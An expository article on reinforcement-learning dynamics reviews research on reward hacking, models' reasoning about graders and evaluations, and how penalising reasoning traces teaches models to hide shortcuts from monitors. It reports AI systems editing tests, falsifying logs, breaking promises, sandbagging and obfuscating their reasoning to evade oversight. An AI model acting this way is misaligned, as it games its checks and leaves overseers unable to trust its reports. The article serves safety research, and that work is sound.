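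$$pA_1+(1-p)A_0=0$$

Since $g=A_1-A_0$, this gives $A_1=(1-p)g$ and $A_0=-pg$. Reflection assumes each batch changes the policy's log-weight on a kind of rollout by $c$ times its frequency times its average advantage. The log-weight for the behaviour therefore rises by $c\,g\,p(1-p)$, and the log-weight for its absence falls by the same amount. The log-odds change by the difference between these two changes, which gives the factor of 2.

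A behaviour becomes more common if its $g$ is positive, less common if its $g$ is negative, and stays at about its original frequency if its $g$ is near zero. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes change slow when the behaviour is very rare or very common. A rare behaviour appears in few rollouts, so few updates reinforce it. When nearly every rollout contains the behaviour, there are few rollouts without it to compare them with.

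Take two behaviours with the same $g$, and suppose that $2cg=0.1$ per training step.

| Frequency | $p(1-p)$ | Rise in log-odds per step | Rise in frequency per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.00196 | 0.004 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.26 percentage points |

The log-odds of the more common behaviour rise about eight times as fast. Its frequency rises about 67 times as fast, because converting log-odds back into a frequency multiplies the rate by $p(1-p)$ a second time. At these rates, a behaviour would take about 500 steps to grow from 2% to 20%, but only another 130 to reach 80%. Someone who checked only its frequency could see almost no change for most of the run, followed by a rapid rise. Measuring $g$ early would give more warning of that rise.

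The model that Clay and colleagues trained to produce a film quotation similarly made no progress for about 40 steps before it learned the task. That case also shows why $g$ may change during training. If the behaviour alone determines the reward, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $g$ is about 7.1 when the behaviour's frequency is 2% and 2.5 when it is 20%. The log-odds then move less than three times as fast at 20% as at 2%, instead of eight times as fast. Forecasting a long run therefore requires measuring $g$ repeatedly during the run.

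A developer who wants reinforcement learning to strengthen a rare behaviour can first make that behaviour more common. Beam rarely declined to answer factual questions, so Reflection trained it beforehand on examples in which about two-thirds of the responses declined and one-third gave correct answers.

### How well the forecasts did

Reflection derived a similar equation for the average reward $R$:

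$$\frac{dR}{dt}=c\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. Training can raise the reward faster when the rewards for attempts at the same task differ more, because it can shift probability from worse attempts to better ones. For a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time but only about 0.22 when it succeeds 95% of the time, so progress slows as the policy improves.

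The forecast had to beat a simpler guide, the *pass@k ceiling*. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt, but the original model still solved more problems than the trained one when both had many attempts. If training mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes solve, its pass@k before training sets a rough limit on the gain. The limit alone doesn't determine how quickly the reward will approach it.

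Reflection fitted $c$ on one completed run and used it to predict the gain in each part of the reward across 318 post-training runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for about 62% of the variation in actual gains, and the pass@k ceiling for about 21%.

This is a large improvement, but a correlation only measures whether runs with larger predicted gains also had larger actual gains. Doubling every forecast would not change it. All the runs came from one company, and a developer with a different training recipe would need to refit $c$.

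Another of Reflection's results suggests that a model's starting score is a poor guide to how fast it will learn. The company rewrote the reasoning in its example conversations to be shorter and less formulaic, then trained a new starting model on them. The new model scored the same as the old one in Reflection's conversation tests, but it improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning. A wider spread of rewards could explain this, though Reflection does not give that as the reason.

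In a separate test, Reflection used the behaviour equation to forecast misbehaviours that a grader could detect. It used the same learning constant as before and measured only rollouts from before training. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions. Reflection then used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed formulaic layouts and unnecessary formatting.

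Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size. But this test is in one way stronger evidence than the 318 runs, because it involved changing the reward. If a habit grows under one reward and shrinks under another, and the rest of the training stays the same, the reward is the likely cause.

### Pressure from other tasks

The behaviour equation tracks one behaviour at a time and uses a single constant for everything else about the training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for individual rollouts, but adds a factor for how strongly an update based on one rollout affects other rollouts, including those for different prompts. A behaviour can then become more common on tasks where it isn't rewarded, because something similar is rewarded elsewhere. For example, Beam picked up its needless follow-up questions from other training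 tasks.

For a small update, the effects of different tasks add up. If $J_m$ is the average reward on task $m$, the change in a behaviour's frequency is approximately

$$\Delta p\approx\alpha\sum_m \nabla_\theta p\cdot\nabla_\theta J_m$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each term measures how far a parameter change that raises the reward on task $m$ also raises the frequency of the behaviour. The same sum can separate the parts of a reward. Suppose maths problems raise the frequency of answer-checking by 0.4 percentage points and programming problems raise it by 0.1, while a penalty on length lowers it by 0.3. The developer would see only the net rise of 0.2 points. Removing the penalty would make the habit grow two and a half times as fast.

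Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address those pressures and not just the resulting behaviour. They also argue that measurements would give researchers common ground in a debate that still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

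Such a framework can only track traits that someone can define and detect. It could explain very well how often a model writes a sentence about honesty without showing which of several motives produced the sentence.

### When a behaviour only accompanies the reward

A large $g$ shows that a behaviour is associated with higher reward, but the behaviour may not have caused it. Suppose the model writes "13 × 2 = 26, so the answer checks out" mainly after sound work. The line will have a high reward advantage even if it never changes an answer. It may also become more common during training, because the update reinforces the sound work that usually precedes it. A developer could then forecast the increase correctly from $g$ but be wrong to conclude that the checking line improved the model's maths.

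A randomised edit can separate the two. The developer takes a set of unfinished solutions, adds the line to a random half, and has the policy finish them all. Because the split is random, the earlier work should be equally good in both halves on average, so any large difference in reward comes from the line. By the rule of thumb from the section on spreading one grade over many steps, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 200 solutions in each half.

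Editing finished answers and grading them again, as Tiwari and colleagues did with rephrased solutions, measures only how a feature affects the grade. Using the unfinished solutions also measures how the feature affects the rest of the solution.

Neither edit shows whether the reward would make the behaviour more common. Testing that requires comparing two training runs that differ only in the reward, like those in the previous section. One pair may not be enough, because random differences between runs can also change behaviour.

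Measuring the same model twice can give different results. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-4B model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% across evaluations, so a two-point change between checkpoints could be noise. The study also used interventions to find where the gain from reinforcement learning came from. Its main method, RL-REPLACE, raised accuracy by 8.4 points and recovered 85% to 100% of the gain on each year's problems. An intervention that affected only the opening of the solution raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The study concludes that reinforcement learning mainly contributes a few decisions that the original model would not make.

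*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied agents that search for information before answering. Within each attempt, it divided four roles between the trained and untrained versions of an agent: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Testing all 16 ways of dividing the roles showed how much each one contributed.

A smaller example with two roles shows how the method divides the credit. Suppose the untrained agent answers 20% of questions correctly, and different combinations give these results:

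| Trained version handles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither role | 20% |
| Reasoning only | 30% |
| Answer extraction only | 35% |
| Both roles | 50% |

Trained reasoning adds 10 points on its own and 15 when combined with trained extraction, an average of 12.5. Trained extraction adds 15 points on its own and 20 when combined with trained reasoning, an average of 17.5. These averages are *Shapley values*, and they always add up to the total gain, here 30 points. That total is 5 points more than the sum of the gains from training each role alone, so the trained roles work better together.

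The trained search agents gained up to 32 points, but better search queries accounted for at most 15% of the gain. A rise in a search agent's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the reward taught it to search better. In larger models, and in those that already gave answers in the right format, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. The method doesn't use the rewards, so it identifies which skills improved but not which part of the reward improved them.

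### Reasoning about the grader

Some behaviours worth tracking concern the grader. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of *metagaming*, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For instance, a model asked to fix software might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. OpenAI examined part of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training.

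During this part of training, which included no alignment tasks, the model went from saying it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to saying so in 20.6%. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid penalties, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

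In another test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain level on a set of questions would block its deployment. Over the course of training, the model reasoned about being evaluated much more often. There was no significant increase when OpenAI reversed the rule, so that scoring below the same level would block deployment. The increase therefore depended on the incentive and was more than a phrase becoming common everywhere through training.

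Metagaming did not by itself lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. The later stages of training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities training → release | Misaligned actions, same period |
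|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Deliberately poor answers | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI gives two possible explanations for the apparent success in the last row. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Counting written remarks can't distinguish between the two.

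Outsiders can do similar studies on open models. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) counted how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially when the developers trained the model to imitate examples, collapsed when they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Measuring only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the collapse. They also cite earlier work by AISI and the company Goodfire, in which the rate roughly doubled between two released versions of Olmo that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

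A model's reasoning traces are not enough to establish even that it is just seeking reward in the current task, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without mentioning them. In comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3 recalls that people commonly reacted to its traces by concluding that it was just seeking reward in this way and was therefore less worrying.

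### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoided relying on the reasoning trace. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones.

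Testing this with a prompt is unreliable because a model may not treat claims in the prompt as true. In the test outlined in the previous section, the researchers instead trained copies of the model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented the desired fact as true.

Changing one belief would not be enough to show why the model's behaviour changed. Suppose the documents say that graders prefer *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or have read about them so often that it produces them more readily.

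The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer comprehensions and developers prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers them})-\text{rate}(\text{developer prefers them})$$

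If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 35%, the gap is 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

The researchers measured this gap at several checkpoints of a capabilities-focused o3 run with no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

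Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the two copies behaved similarly. At the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test with falsified reports gave a similar result.

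To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. This version had a grader gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly, and its gap rose much less. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps showed each model favouring the authority it had learned to please.

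These checks support using the measure to compare models or checkpoints. They give less support for drawing conclusions from a single score, since even the ordinary gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points. The test also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

Alignment tests are harder to interpret if a model is reward-seeking. It may keep a promise because it infers that the test rewards honesty, then break a similar promise when it thinks nobody is checking. Training it on more examples of honesty might only teach it that graders now reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing checkpoints throughout training, not only the finished model.

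### Why Olmo 3 gave a different result

In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo's reinforcement learning may not have made it more reward-seeking. Alternatively, the invented documents may not have given it firm beliefs about the grader, in which case the test could not have detected reward-seeking. Asking each copy what its grader prefers, using different wording from the documents, would help to separate these explanations. So would repeating the test on an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader.

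The result is easier to interpret alongside Bharadwaj and Kirk's. In the same family of models, reinforcement learning increased how often the model talked about being tested, but no corresponding shift towards the grader appeared in the test of reward-seeking. Remarks about evaluation may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how beliefs about the grader affect behaviour.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training should favour reward-seeking over habits that earn reward without the AI thinking about reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as "run the program before submitting it" earns reward only on some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help on almost all of them. Updates from many different tasks can therefore reinforce reward-seeking.

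In the toy model, a reward-seeking pattern that is very rare at the start can still dominate if the tasks are varied enough. On a log-log plot of the pattern's initial frequency and task variety, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. If the slope were −1, for example, a pattern that was initially ten times rarer would need ten times as much task variety to dominate.

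Differences in the variety of training tasks could partly explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results. But the models also differ in pretraining and in how much reinforcement learning they received, so comparing them can't test this. A fairer experiment would train some copies of one model on a narrow set of tasks and others on a broad set, give each the same number of updates, and measure the grader gap at matching checkpoints.

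## What happens when reasoning text enters the reward

If training makes a model more responsive to what its grader rewards, a grader that reads the reasoning trace can change what the model writes there. Developers have a reason to use such a grader, because models often describe their misconduct plainly in the trace, and penalizing those descriptions seems like an easy way to discourage the misconduct.

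### Two ways to avoid the same penalty

Suppose the bakery asks a model for a program that works out how many bags to fill each day, and checks it with a few weak tests. The model can pass by writing a program that works, or by taking a shortcut that satisfies the tests but would fail on other days. A program that passes earns 1 point. A monitor that reads only the trace takes away 1 point if the trace discusses a shortcut. Programs that pass then earn these rewards:

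| Conduct | Trace discusses a shortcut | Trace doesn't discuss one |
|---|---|---|
| Working program | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 |

The two rows are identical. A model that takes a shortcut and discusses it in the trace can raise its reward from 0 to 1 either by doing the job properly or by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. The reward is the same for both, so it doesn't steer training toward either one. The penalty also applies when a model considers a shortcut, rejects it and writes a working program, although a developer would probably be glad to read that trace.

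Here are the rewards and GRPO advantages for a group of four rollouts.

| Rollout | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Working program | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1) |
| Shortcut, discussed | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| Shortcut, not discussed | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |

The penalty turns the update against the shortcut the model discussed, as the designer intended. But it also strengthens the update in favour of the undisclosed shortcut, from +0.58 to +1, because that rollout's reward is now further above the group's average.

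A penalty can plausibly improve conduct early in training and make it worse later. Under the selection rule from the CoinRun example, each pattern's share grows in proportion to its average reward. Suppose 60% of attempts are honest and succeed half the time, 38% are shortcuts that the model discusses, and 2% are shortcuts that it doesn't. One round with the penalty eliminates the discussed shortcuts, and cheating falls from 40% of attempts to 6%. But an undisclosed shortcut earns twice as much reward as an average honest attempt, so cheating then rises to 12%, 21%, 35% and 52% over the next four rounds, and the monitor flags none of it. Real training is slower and messier than this example.

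### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published the first experimental demonstration in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They started with a monitor that had no effect on the reward. While OpenAI trained its most advanced reasoning model at the time on programming tasks, a weaker model, GPT-4o, checked the attempts for cheating. The model in training had found two exploits that worked in nearly every task, and the researchers could later identify both with a simple text search. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the trace.

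The researchers then included a monitor in the reward for a less advanced model, which had to make all the tests in a small codebase pass. The prompt prohibited editing the tests, but the model could still edit them. The researchers counted a rollout as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed any of them once the edits were undone. This let them measure cheating without relying on the trace.

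When only passing the tests earned reward, the model cheated more and more. The monitor, which read only the trace in this experiment, caught almost all of the cheating by halfway through training. Another model earned reward only if it passed the tests *and* did not trigger the monitor. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

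Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished work. Each model attempted a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the model with the penalty solved more tasks honestly than the model without it and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the accepted solutions of the model with the penalty, while the other model's rate stayed low. But by midway through training, the model without the penalty often couldn't produce an attempt the monitor would accept.

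A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before cheating rises. Baker and colleagues point out that there may be no such measure for harder and more varied tasks. The monitor's reports would then suggest that the problem had gone away.

The experiment was deliberately simple. A monitor that saw the model's actions would have had a good chance of noticing the edited tests. The exploits also required little planning. A model may find it harder to carry out a complicated exploit without writing about it, but Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

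### Google's accidental penalty

Google later saw a similar pattern in a run where nobody had meant to grade the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

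| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | −61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | +26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the 26% rise applies to the number of reward hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen by about a tenth, from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the problem was shrinking.

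After Google hid the reasoning from the grader, hacking-related terms stayed about as common throughout a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because hacking often grows during training anyway, as it did in OpenAI's run without a penalty. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed accidents of their own.

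### The same score for very different conduct

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by penalising something harder to fake than wording. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalised a model for settling on its answer early. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems where the reward depended on a single visible test. The model could pass by writing a program that handled only that test, and hidden tests showed whether the program worked. A model that uses this exploit doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can settle on its answer almost immediately.

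To measure this, the researchers cut a trace short and had the policy answer at once, four times. The commitment at cut $j$ is the share of those answers $a_{j,n}$ that match the answer $a$ the policy eventually gave:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_{j,n}=a]$$

One monitor used a weighted average over five cuts, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace. Another used a single cut at 25%. The reward was

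$$R=R_{\text{env}}-\max(z,0)$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's commitment exceeds its group's average. A third monitor was a probe that read the network's activations.

All three monitors did reasonably well on saved rollouts. Given one rollout with the exploit and one without, each ranked the one with the exploit as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time. A language model that judged the text was right only 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the researchers left it out of training. They then trained three policies against each of the other monitors, changing only the random seed.

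| Monitor in the reward | Typical monitor score after training | Rollouts that passed only the visible test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Commitment at five cuts | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Commitment at one cut | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| Probe | About $10^{-9}$ | 95% to 97% |

All six policies trained on commitment had a median score of zero, but the exploit had become dominant in three of them. Those three had changed how their traces began, which satisfied the measurement without affecting the final program. Among the three policies trained with one cut, the one that used the exploit most had the lowest average score.

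The probe failed for a different reason. The researchers had tested it at the end of the program, but during training the software read it after some added text, where its score was close to zero from the first step, so it provided almost no training signal. Three runs per monitor are too few to show which monitor is better, but they show that a score of zero can accompany very different behaviour. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check of behaviour that is not part of the reward, which the hidden tests provided here.

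### When grading reasoning is less risky

Not every reward on a trace encourages concealment. Zhou and Tao cite 2026 work by other researchers that classifies trace rewards as *aligned* with, *orthogonal* to or *in conflict* with an outcome reward.

The outcome reward and the trace reward are aligned when the reasoning that earns a good grade also helps to produce a good result. If a model can't solve the bakery problem without writing out the steps, a reward for writing 96 − 70 = 26 correctly also makes the right answer more likely. The rewards are orthogonal when the graded feature makes no difference to the result. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language is nearly orthogonal, although it slightly reduced performance. The rewards conflict when the outcome reward encourages behaviour that the trace reward discourages the model from writing about. Training can then preserve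 the unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

The same trace reward can conflict with one set of tests and not with another. If the bakery improves its tests so that shortcuts fail, an undisclosed shortcut earns 0 and a working program still earns 1. The model then gains nothing by hiding the shortcut, and the developer has little need for the penalty. A developer is most tempted to use the penalty when they can't find or fix the loophole, which is also when the penalty is most likely to teach the model to hide shortcuts.

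Researchers had generally regarded step grading as the safer choice. Uesato and colleagues, for example, recommended it where people need to rely on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues argue that their results complicate this view, because a penalty from a trace monitor is also a process reward, and it made the reasoning less informative. These views are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on which feature of the trace earns the reward. A grade for sound arithmetic and a penalty for admitting a shortcut are both process rewards, but they create very different incentives.

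Even a grade for correctness can create a mild conflict. If a model recalls the answer to the bakery problem, it might score lower for saying so than for writing five tidy lines of arithmetic to justify the answer.

A developer can check whether the trace grader's reward conflicts with the outcome reward before training by comparing rollouts within each task, as in the previous section. The two conflict if the rollouts that the grader would penalise earn more outcome reward than the others. The result may not hold for the whole run, because the policy can learn exploits it didn't use at the start.

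### Spillover from rewards on the output

Leaving the trace out of the reward avoids direct pressure on it, but the trace can still change. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a property of the final output can also suppress that property in the reasoning, an effect called *spillover*.

Suppose the bakery's programming model also writes a short summary for the user, and a grader that never sees the trace penalises summaries that admit to a shortcut. Write $c$ for the trace, $y$ for the output and $P(y)$ for the penalty. The penalty's contribution to the policy gradient is

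$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[P(y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty depends only on $y$, but the first gradient changes the probability of the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two mechanisms, each corresponding to one of the gradients.

The first gradient reinforces traces that tend to lead to acceptable outputs. The summary is less likely to mention a shortcut if the trace never discusses it, so training favours traces that leave it out, even though no grader reads them. The second gradient applies to the output's tokens, but the same parameters also generate the trace, so training the network to produce summaries that look safe may make its reasoning look safe too.

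The paper proposes a remedy for each mechanism. *Reward targeting* keeps the output penalty away from the trace's tokens. If $A^{\text{task}}$ is the advantage from doing the task and $A^{\text{pen}}$ the contribution of the penalty, the two parts of the rollout get

$$A_{\text{trace}}=A^{\text{task}},\qquad A_{\text{output}}=A^{\text{task}}+A^{\text{pen}}$$

The other remedy, *mind and face*, has one model write the trace and another write the output, so that training on how the output is presented doesn't directly change the parameters that produce the reasoning. Compared with ordinary training, the remedies made traces easier to monitor in two of three settings, with similar or better task performance.

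Rohin Shah, commenting on the 2025 research note, pointed out that its exploit was easy to carry out with little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn rules specific to that task. His first objection still stands, but the second is weaker now because Zhou and Tao cite later work in which training on outputs alone also obscured the reasoning on other tasks.

Training usually penalizes a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. This penalty may also affect the trace, because it applies to every token, including the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding this penalty led a model to exploit its tasks while its trace described solving them properly.

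This may be because the reference copy rarely writes about cheating. The penalty for a token depends on the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the policy and the reference copy. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference copy gives it 0.005, the logarithm is about 4.6. If the reference copy gives it 0.25 instead, the logarithm is only about 0.7. Honest-sounding reasoning could therefore receive a smaller penalty than a frank account of the exploit. But the models trained without the penalty showed more misalignment in other tests.

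### Three policies for developers

The most cautious policy is to grade no traces. OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of leading models in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Light pressure had produced a better model in its experiment, but OpenAI warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. Ungraded traces may contain unsuitable material, so OpenAI suggested showing users a summary written by a separate model.

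This policy gives up some performance or convenience to keep the traces useful as evidence. Baker and colleagues call this a *monitorability tax*. The loss could be substantial for a developer who wants to use PRMs on problems where right answers are rare. The policy also does not address spillover.

A less strict policy is to grade reasoning for correctness but not for conduct. A grader would mark down a false equation but not a remark about exploiting the tests. This keeps most of the benefit of step rewards and avoids the clearest conflicts. The boundary is hard to enforce, because a language model asked to judge whether a step is sound may well give a low score to "I'll write something that only passes the test". A developer could check for this by adding such remarks to sound solutions and seeing whether the scores fall. Baker and colleagues also suggest applying process rewards to only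 part of the trace, but did not test this.

The third policy is to run a monitor but keep its verdicts out of the reward. Developers can use the verdicts to find faulty tasks, as happened during OpenAI's own training run, or to block suspicious outputs after training. This preserves much of the monitor's value, but if developers repair only the exploits that the monitor catches, training may still reinforce the others. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect, but they considered it possible.

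Deleting flagged rollouts from the training data creates a stronger selection pressure, because those rollouts no longer earn any reward while exploits the monitor missed still earn full reward. Filtering can therefore have much the same effect as a penalty. Of the three policies, the evidence best supports the last, provided that the monitor doesn't decide which rollouts earn reward and that developers check conduct by other means. Correctness grading can be reasonable alongside it where the trace and outcome rewards are aligned.

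### GRAFT: changing where the model learns

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor during training without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from suspicious rollouts but tries to keep what it learns from them in a removable part of the network. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters.
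2. Generate rollouts with both adapters switched on. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
3. Also train the retain adapter by itself on *anchor* tasks, which usually offer no opportunity to cheat, so that the model learns to work without the forget adapter.
4. Delete the forget adapter after training.

Write $\ell_U$, $\ell_F$ and $\ell_A$ for the total training losses on unflagged, flagged and anchor rollouts, and $N$ for the number of rollouts. The gradients for the retain adapter's parameters $\theta_R$ and the forget adapter's parameters $\theta_F$ are

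$$g_R=\frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\left[\ell_U+0\cdot\ell_F+\ell_A\right],\qquad g_F=\frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\left[\ell_U+2\,\ell_F\right]$$

GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average used as the baseline. In the earlier group of four, with only the discussed shortcut flagged, the baseline would be two-thirds. The working program and both shortcuts would get an advantage of +0.77, and the failed attempt would get −1.54. Hiding a shortcut from the monitor therefore wouldn't increase its advantage. But the undisclosed shortcut still updates the retain adapter, so the method needs something else to stop that adapter from learning it.

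The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. The model had to write both a program containing the solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat in several ways. The monitor detected only one of them. A reward penalty eliminated that one, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, but deleting the forget adapter reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's, roughly matching the best alternatives.

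A control run supports the idea that routing the updates reduced cheating. When every rollout updated both adapters, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one adapter. GRAFT also reduced cheating more than any other tested method across six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, although those experiments combined it with a limited reward penalty.

Ward and colleagues then tried a version of GRAFT on Qwen3-32B, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the example attempts at programming tasks contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They tested the trained models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat:

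| Training | Share of tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Only honest examples | About 30% |
| GRAFT | 0% |
| Two adapters without routing | About 80% |

The GRAFT model solved as many tasks correctly as the one trained only on honest examples. Without the prompt to cheat, GRAFT's advantage was much less clear, because models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each method also had only one training run.

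Three things could explain why deleting the forget adapter removed kinds of cheating that the monitor never flagged. The model may have had little reason to explore those kinds of cheating once it had learned an easier exploit. The forget adapter may have made undetected cheating so likely that further rewards for it caused only small updates, or it may have absorbed most of the updates from those rewards. Ward and colleagues have limited evidence for the last two explanations. The first can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because in imitation training the model does not choose its own examples.

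The method can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, since there are no honest rollouts to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Anchor tasks help prevent this, but a developer may not have any that are free of loopholes. Without anchor training, performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six toy tasks, though omitting it made no significant difference in the arithmetic game.

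Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which a reward penalty was known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple programs with deliberate blind spots. A language model that reads reasoning traces makes less predictable mistakes, and GRAFT has not yet been tested with one as the monitor.

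## Checking for reasoning that was graded by accident

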